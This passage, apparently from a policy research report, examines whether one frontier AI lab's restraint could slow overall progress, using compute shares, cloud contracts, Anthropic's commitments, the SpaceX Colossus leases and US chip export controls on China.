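The result is fairly robust. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the effective number would be 4.1. The effective number was 4.6 at the end of 2024, so the five labs' shares stayed about as even over a year in which their combined compute grew more than fourfold.

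A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out Chinese labs, because Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much compute each one uses. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad. If all of it went to frontier AI, which is unrealistic, the effective number would rise to 5.4 if a single Chinese lab had it, or to 6.0 if five labs shared it equally. Yet five labs with 200,000 chips each are probably less of a threat to a leader's cap than one lab with a million. The effective number measures how evenly labs share compute, not how close each lab is to the frontier.

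Amazon and Microsoft are also missing, because Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute their labs use and thinks it might be a lot. New firms are missing too, but most are too small to change the result much.

The effective number can also be too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top places on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026. The effective number is 2.9 if we count only those three labs.

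So a reasonable range is about three to six developers, including the one that holds back, which leaves two to five rivals. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of breaking a leader's cap in a given period, the cap holds 49% of the time with two rivals and 17% of the time with five.

### What it costs to compete

A single training run is cheap compared with a leading developer's total compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $190 million at 30% utilization and about $560 million at 10%, which is more typical of reinforcement learning. A run ten times larger costs $1.9 billion even at 30% utilization, which is more than most startups can raise but only about 12% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2025.

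Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown four- to fivefold each year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. These rates imply that the largest runs cost three to four times as much each year, and that a budget that paid for a frontier run two years ago would now cover about a tenth of one.

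Staying competitive between training runs is the larger expense. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion in 2026. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports that by August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion through 2030. Anthropic started much smaller. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

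Frontier-scale compute also requires building data centers. Bogaart and colleagues project that the hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending by hyperscalers and other companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

A new developer doesn't need to have all this money up front, however. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money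 from the racks, and Broadcom has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. A similar arrangement, with support from Google, raised about $15.2 billion for five data centers.

The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. The difference is partly because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. By October, Broadcom was willing to support a lease nearly twice as large, worth $63 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

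Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, which had fast-growing revenue and suppliers that profit when it expands, but it is less obviously right for a newcomer. A company with no customers would have to persuade a supplier to guarantee its debts, because lenders would have no record to judge it by, and suppliers with more orders than chips have little reason to take that risk. Revenue is also unevenly distributed, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

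Established labs also face a lot of financial risk. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab with such commitments has to keep earning enough to pay for them, which makes a long pause expensive.

### How far new entrants got

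xAI is the best example of a company buying its way to frontier-scale compute, and it shows that a determined and very rich newcomer can do so in two to three years. Musk founded it in 2023. In 2024 it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, which would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. That September it opened the first phase of Colossus, its own data center near Memphis, with 100,000 chips. Capital spending on Colossus was $6 billion that year. By the end of 2025, xAI had about 35% as much compute as OpenAI.

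A developer can have frontier-scale compute without having a frontier model. In October 2026, SpaceXAI held none of the top places on the capabilities index, and SpaceX had begun renting out a large part of its computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

Meta had more money and a longer history in AI. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model, on 16,000 H100s, using about twice the training compute of GPT-4. It never released its next large model, Behemoth, and it rebuilt its AI division in 2025. It spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, offered researchers very large pay packages, and promised the new lab industry-leading compute. Renting the million H100-equivalents the lab used at the end of 2025 would cost about $12 billion a year at the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts.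 Meta was also absent from the top places a year after the rebuilding began.

Amazon, one of the three largest cloud companies, also develops its own large models. Its model Ergo is the best American model with downloadable weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Ergo was about six months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Amazon presumably had far better access to chips than Kimi's developer, Moonshot. It is unclear how much Amazon spent on Ergo, so the comparison is better evidence that a parent company's large supply of chips guarantees little than of what it costs to build a model six months behind the best closed ones.

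Startups operate on a smaller scale. Reflection AI, which develops its own models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month ($1.8 billion a year) for compute in 2026. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, Reflection would get about 46,000, less than 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

None of these companies had passed the leaders by late 2026, but the sample is small, and Meta and SpaceXAI are still expanding. Anthropic was a minor buyer of compute in 2023, and a count made then might easily have left it out.

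### Why there is no sharp threshold

Meta and SpaceXAI together used about a quarter of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 and still trailed on capability. A lab also needs good data, methods that work at large scale, and researchers who know how to use the chips. Developers also differ in efficiency, so two labs with the same number of chips can produce models of different quality.

A lab can also lead without having the most compute. Anthropic raised the frontier in June 2026 and again in November. It spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the full year, equivalent to $37.5 billion over nine months. The two companies may pay different prices, and OpenAI may spend more of its money late in the year. Still, the gap is large enough that ranking labs by compute is a poor way to predict which one will build the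 next leading model.

At the lower end, having less compute mostly means that a run takes longer. Reflection would need about 85 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, using all of its roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilization. During that time it could do no experiments and serve no customers. A run of 10²⁷ would take more than two years, by which point the result would be out of date. A frontier run stops being practical for Reflection somewhere between those two sizes, but the threshold is imprecise and rises whenever the company rents more chips.

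Developers can also change their capacity faster than data-center construction times suggest. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A rival that sees an opening can also buy short-term compute if it has the money and a supplier has spare chips.

A lab deciding whether its restraint will matter can therefore use a rival's compute to estimate how likely the rival is to exceed the cap, but can't tell from compute alone whether it will.

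### Will compute concentrate in two labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis works out where this would lead. It assumes that the two labs start with 20% of the world's operational AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's total triples. Their combined share after t years is then

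$$\text{share}(t) = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

This share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the calculation a naïve illustration, and the result depends heavily on the difference between two fast growth rates. The table keeps the labs' growth at fourfold and varies the world's growth.

| World growth per year | Two labs' share after 2.5 years | After 5 years |
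|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 32% | 52% |
| 3-fold | 41% | 84% |
| 2.5-fold | 65% | Impossible (over 100%) |

Each of these rates has some support. Total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the compute that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Unless sales growth speeds up, growth in total compute will eventually slow to that rate.

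The projection for the labs has held up so far. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and their computing power should grow somewhat faster than their spending as chips improve. They also have the income to continue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

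Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects faster concentration, with OpenAI and Anthropic controlling most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. In his forecast, the world adds 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and the two labs take half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets the new capacity will soon have more compute than all the older data centers combined.

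The labs' known plans fall well short of this. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capacity is due to rise from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 9.5 a year later. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 5 or 6, the two labs would add about 11 gigawatts in 2027, less than a quarter of Patel's 50. They would need to sign many more contracts quickly for his forecast to come true.

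Concentration also has a limit, because once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch AI estimates that for the labs' compute to keep quadrupling from that point, capital spending would have to start at around $1 trillion and more than double every year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leading labs' growth would slow, though they would still have far more compute than everyone else.

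If the projection's growth rates held for five years, and the other three labs grew only as fast as the world total, the effective number of developers would fall from 4.5 to about 2.9. Meta's lab, which had 57% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, would have about 14% as much. A leader that held back would then have one strong rival and several much weaker ones. Google is the company most likely to change this result, because it already owns enough chips to do so by giving more to DeepMind.

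## Where does a restrained lab's compute go?

When a lab trains less, the chips it rents stay in their data centers. If a large buyer ordered less for several years, chipmakers might make fewer chips, but in 2026 other buyers were waiting for them. According to Epoch AI, tight supply had raised the hourly price of renting an AI chip by about 30% between the start of the year and May.

The most profitable use for the spare chips is serving customers. A training cluster can usually run inference, which needs less coordination between chips than training does. Inference doesn't build a stronger model, though its revenue helps pay for the next one. The lab could also give the chips to safety research, such as more thorough testing of its current model. But a safety team would probably struggle to use hundreds of thousands of extra chips at short notice, and methods that make a model follow instructions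 better also make it more useful. Experiments and smaller training runs are easier to expand, but they add to the overhang that the lab can use when it resumes.

A lab that wants its spare chips to add nothing to anyone's capability has to leave them idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 300,000 H100-equivalents cost about $5.3 billion a year whether or not the lab uses them. If the lab gives up the capacity instead, the cloud company will rent it to someone else, quite possibly a rival.

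Labs don't control all of the compute that runs their models. Cloud companies sell access to Claude and to OpenAI's models from their own data centers. Epoch AI puts this at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and for OpenAI it may add as much as a quarter to the company's own fleet. The labs may be unable to move these chips to research, so training less wouldn't free them.

### What the contracts allow

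Anthropic had to describe its largest cloud contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) set out the terms. OpenAI has made no such filing, so the sizes of its contracts below come from a tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits. The Amazon figure for OpenAI is Amazon's $248 billion from the two labs minus Anthropic's minimum.

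| Lab and supplier | Size | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | Breach, or any part Microsoft hasn't delivered |
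| Anthropic, SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| OpenAI, Oracle | About $300 billion | Not public |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public |
| OpenAI, Amazon | About $138 billion | Not public |

OpenAI also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026, on undisclosed terms.

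If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It is not public whether Anthropic may sublet the compute it doesn't use. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include financing agreements and a chip lease but no cloud service contract, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

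The minimums make restraint expensive, but they may also keep chips away from rivals. A lab that has to pay for capacity anyway has little reason to hand it back and will probably find some use for it. (This assumes that Google and Amazon can't resell what Anthropic leaves idle. Whether they can isn't public either.) The SpaceXAI agreements have the opposite effect. At full capacity they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, slightly more than the $34 billion a year that Sean calculates as the average minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. They are also the easiest to leave, so ending them would be the obvious way for Anthropic to cut its bills during a long slowdown, but that would return a very large number of chips to a company that trains its own models.

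### How Colossus 1 changed hands

On May 6, 2026, SpaceX leased Anthropic an entire data center, Colossus 1, although Elon Musk had written in February that Anthropic was "evil". Musk's AI lab had built the site in 2024 to train its Grok models. It held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. That was roughly half the compute Musk's lab was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using.

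Grok had too few users to need all the site's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips, so its remaining costs were mostly electricity and a small staff. The analyst expected the deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, with more than $2.5 billion of that as cash profit, enough that few owners would leave the chips idle.

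Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic expected to have the whole site within a month. On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for most paying customers.

The deal turned out to cover two data centers, Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. According to the prospectus, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Gizmodo reported that Musk called it a 180-day lease, with the notice period starting after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October the two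 companies had expanded the agreements to the $120.5 billion in the table and agreed that neither could cancel during initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose some of this capacity as early as April 2027.

SpaceXAI rented out Colossus 1 after moving its training to Colossus 2, where it was working on Grok 5, so the rental was not an act of restraint. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus 1 was also poorly suited to training because it mixed several generations of chips, and large training runs need chips that stay closely synchronized. The case therefore doesn't show that a rival could have trained a frontier model there. But capacity that is only good for inference still helps a rival train, because Anthropic can serve customers from Colossus 1 and use the chips this frees elsewhere for training.

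The speed of the transfer matters most for a lab considering restraint. One developer's surplus compute reached a competitor within weeks, although the two had been openly hostile three months earlier. The leasing business has since become hard for SpaceX to give up. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly because of computing leases.

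### If one lab halves its training

Suppose five labs each have 20 units of compute and use half for research and training and half for customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. If Lab A halves the compute it uses for research and training, it frees 5 units, or 5% of the five labs' total. At the end of 2025, 5% of the five leading developers' compute was about 306,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the capacity of Colossus 1.

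The table compares three things that could happen to the freed units. It assumes that rivals had no other chips to rent, that the freed chips suit their software, and that nobody builds new capacity in the meantime.

| Use of the freed 5 units | Lab A, customers | Lab A, research and training | Four rivals, research and training | All five, research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
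| Lab A serves more users | 15 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Rivals rent them and split them evenly between both uses | 10 | 5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Rivals rent them only for research and training | 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If Lab A keeps the chips and serves more users, the five labs' combined compute for research and training falls by 10%. If rivals rent the chips and use them the way they use the rest of their fleets, it falls by only 5%. If rivals use them only for research and training, it doesn't fall at all.

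It also matters who rents the chips, because the largest frontier step depends on the strongest rival's compute rather than on the total. If one rival took all 5 units for research and training, it would have 15 units for that work instead of 10. It could then finish a run in 60 days that would have taken 90 days on all 10 units, or train with 1.5 times as much compute in the same time. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, 1.5 times as much compute would bring about 18% of that gain, which is useful but not a great leap.

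The second row of the table also depends on where Lab A's new users come from. If they had been using rivals' models, the rivals would have up to 5 units of idle serving capacity and could train with it, much as if they had rented Lab A's chips, though they would have less revenue to pay for it. Plenty of demand was going unmet in early 2026, when Anthropic was limiting how much its customers could use, so new capacity probably served mostly new use. If everyone already had as much AI as they wanted to pay for, the gain from keeping the chips would be much smaller.

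### The pressure to keep growing

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus left the total of its contractual commitments blank, and outsiders' early estimates were too low. An amendment on November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of this is conditional or carries termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

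A second amendment eight days later raised the total slightly and showed when payments are due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, payments after the first 12 months average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to equal those payments, leaving nothing for salaries and other expenses.

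Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic or invest in it, on terms that reward growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent, which eases the financial pressure at first. But the notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow by about $930 million in a year.

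Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have less direct power than those at most public companies. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay employees in stock. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

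Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining on November 30, after it had gone public, so the listing did not prevent a small measure. A larger one looks less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as telling investors that it won't pace the frontier on its own beyond giving outside evaluators access. He also notes that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. A prospectus has to warn about risks, so this probably overstates how fragile the business is, but stopping research for a year would be awkward after telling investors this.

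### Could customers pay for a slowdown?

A lab that trains less can use the freed chips to serve more customers with the models it already has. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers. Each dollar spent on that compute therefore brought in at least $5.50. Moving half of the remaining compute, about $3 billion worth, to serving customers would have roughly doubled that capacity. Even if the added capacity had earned only a quarter as much per dollar, revenue would have risen by about $4 billion in six months with the same compute bill.

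Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. That would cover almost twice the commitments due over the following year, even with no revenue.

The main doubt is how long customers would keep paying for the same model while rivals improved theirs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality during the third quarter. Growth slowed, but revenue still rose by about 47% that quarter. This suggests that inference revenue could fund a slowdown of several months fairly comfortably, though the evidence is limited because the disadvantage was small and brief and the market was expanding very fast. Over several years the payments rise steeply, and a lab with an old model would have to meet them while its customers had better models to choose from. A slowdown that all the leading labs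 joined would be much easier to afford, since no lab's model would fall far behind.

### Could cloud companies enforce restraint?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave all rent compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so in principle a few suppliers could limit what several labs train. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer has and how they are connected, so it could report unusually big runs or refuse to provide the largest clusters. It would have more trouble judging how capable the resulting model was. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to spot, because it probably looks a lot like running a finished model for users.

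Existing contracts also make it hard for a supplier to limit a lab's compute. If Google or Amazon withheld capacity it had promised, Anthropic could argue that this was a serious breach and try to leave, taking more than $100 billion of guaranteed spending with it. A supplier would have to write any limit into new contracts, and a customer who disliked the limit could go elsewhere. The labs already use several clouds, so one supplier's restraint, like one lab's, could be offset by its competitors.

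Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back its compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The condition did not appear in the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract includes it. Even if it does, Musk, who heads a competing lab, would decide whether Anthropic had caused harm. SpaceX could then use the chips itself or rent them to someone else, so the industry as a whole would have as much compute as before.

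A cloud company can offset a lab's restraint much more easily, because it only has to rent the freed capacity to another customer, as it normally would. Google can also give the capacity to DeepMind. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they lose something if it falls behind, but Google gains if DeepMind takes its place, and both companies can rent to OpenAI.

An agreement among the five hyperscalers would be far more effective, since they own most of the world's AI compute. It would still leave out SpaceX, and competitors who agree to restrict supply risk breaking antitrust law. It is therefore more plausible that a government would enforce limits through cloud companies, as the United States already does for some Chinese customers, than that the companies would limit supply on their own.

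## Do chip export controls keep the number of frontier developers small?

Chinese developers can't buy as many advanced chips as they would pay for. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to sell such chips to China, and it normally refuses them for the best chips. The controls make Chinese companies weaker rivals to a US lab that holds back, but they don't limit that lab's American rivals, which are closer behind.

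### What needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the chip export rules and decides on licenses. The rules cover chips above a set level of computing performance, mainly those for AI data centers, and the servers that contain them. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. A seller needs a license if the buyer is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a license if the buyer is elsewhere but the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

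China could get around a ban on chips by making its own, so BIS also controls chipmaking machines. In October 2023, BIS added more types of machine and extended the license requirement to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foreign chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to order chips abroad.

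BIS relies heavily on sellers to check who their customers are. A seller that ships chips without a required license can face prosecution. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China.

### Four years of changes

The controls have not tightened steadily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It would have let countries and companies obtain large clusters of chips if they accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally withdrew it only in November 2026.

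In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. About six weeks later, it suspended this Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new export controls on rare earths in exchange.

The Trump administration also loosened the controls on chips themselves. In December 2025 it allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 replaced the usual refusal of export licenses for chips of this class with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory and certify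 that US customers have enough supply. It must also give BIS a list of the Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

### Renting what they could not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

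Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 drew attention to this gap. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. At that point, the guidance from May did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licenses for chips going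 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

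$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

By frontier standards, 760 H100s is a tiny number. At 30% utilization, they would take 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and about seven months for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's main model of late 2025.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one. A Chinese developer might therefore rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. It could use them for experiments or to serve customers, but they would be poorly suited to one large training run.

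The effect also depends on how BIS handles license applications. BIS will review each one individually, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Chinese developers may therefore keep some of their access.

### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need at least twice as long without overseas computing power, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), so the rule probably affects it more than it would affect a company with large data centers of its own. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until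 the middle of 2027.

The expectation assumes a complete loss of overseas access, which may not happen. Moonshot may also have other chips. Chinese financing filings, which Moonshot disputes, describe the company renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The delay began before the rule could have had much effect, and one of the sources blamed it partly on US labs' measures against distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The same source said the rule could now push the release into 2027.

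### How much compute Chinese developers have

The table gives estimates for each way that Chinese companies get compute, in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, excluding smuggled ones | About 1 million | – | End of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Through 2025 |
| H200s imported under license | 40,000 | – | December 2025 to November 2026 |
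| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million | 670,000–9 million | 2026 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI and includes Huawei's Ascend chips and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the controls. The smuggling estimate is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate of licensed imports is from Grunewald, and it is small given how much argument the policy change caused.

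Smuggling leaves some traces in public records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. It's harder to say what happened to Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025 but later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

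Rented compute is the least certain part of the estimate. The central figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as relayed by ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The wide range comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which mainly concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rents.

The central estimates add up to 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other totals, 2.7 million from counting supply and 2.8 million from estimating how much compute China's AI services need. The close match gives the estimate some support, but the supply count draws on similar evidence about smuggling and cloud access, and the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork. The true figure for late 2026 is probably higher, because the table's largest row stops at the end of 2025. This may also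 explain why Grunewald puts smuggled and rented chips at almost half of China's compute, while the table implies about 60%.

Chinese chips can't yet replace foreign ones. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is on course to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main AI data center, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye (2026) expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028 in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

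The compute is also spread over many companies and uses. If half of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents were split equally among five frontier developers, each would have 270,000, about 16% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The effective number of developers worldwide would rise from 4.5 to 6.4, but none of the five would be close to the leaders. If one developer had that entire half, it would rank third, ahead of Anthropic's total for the same date, but it would struggle to use all the chips for a single model because they are of several makes and in several countries.

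### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. In a typical case, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 when it was released in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o3 had passed that level.

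That comparison covers models up to December 2025. Kimi K3 brought the lag down to about five months in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* fits a trend line to each country's best models. The lines imply a lag of about six months and don't cross in the future.

No Chinese model had taken the lead by November. That month, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Comparisons limited to publicly available models sometimes show a lead of only three or four months. A fair estimate for late 2026 is four to nine months, well within the earlier range.

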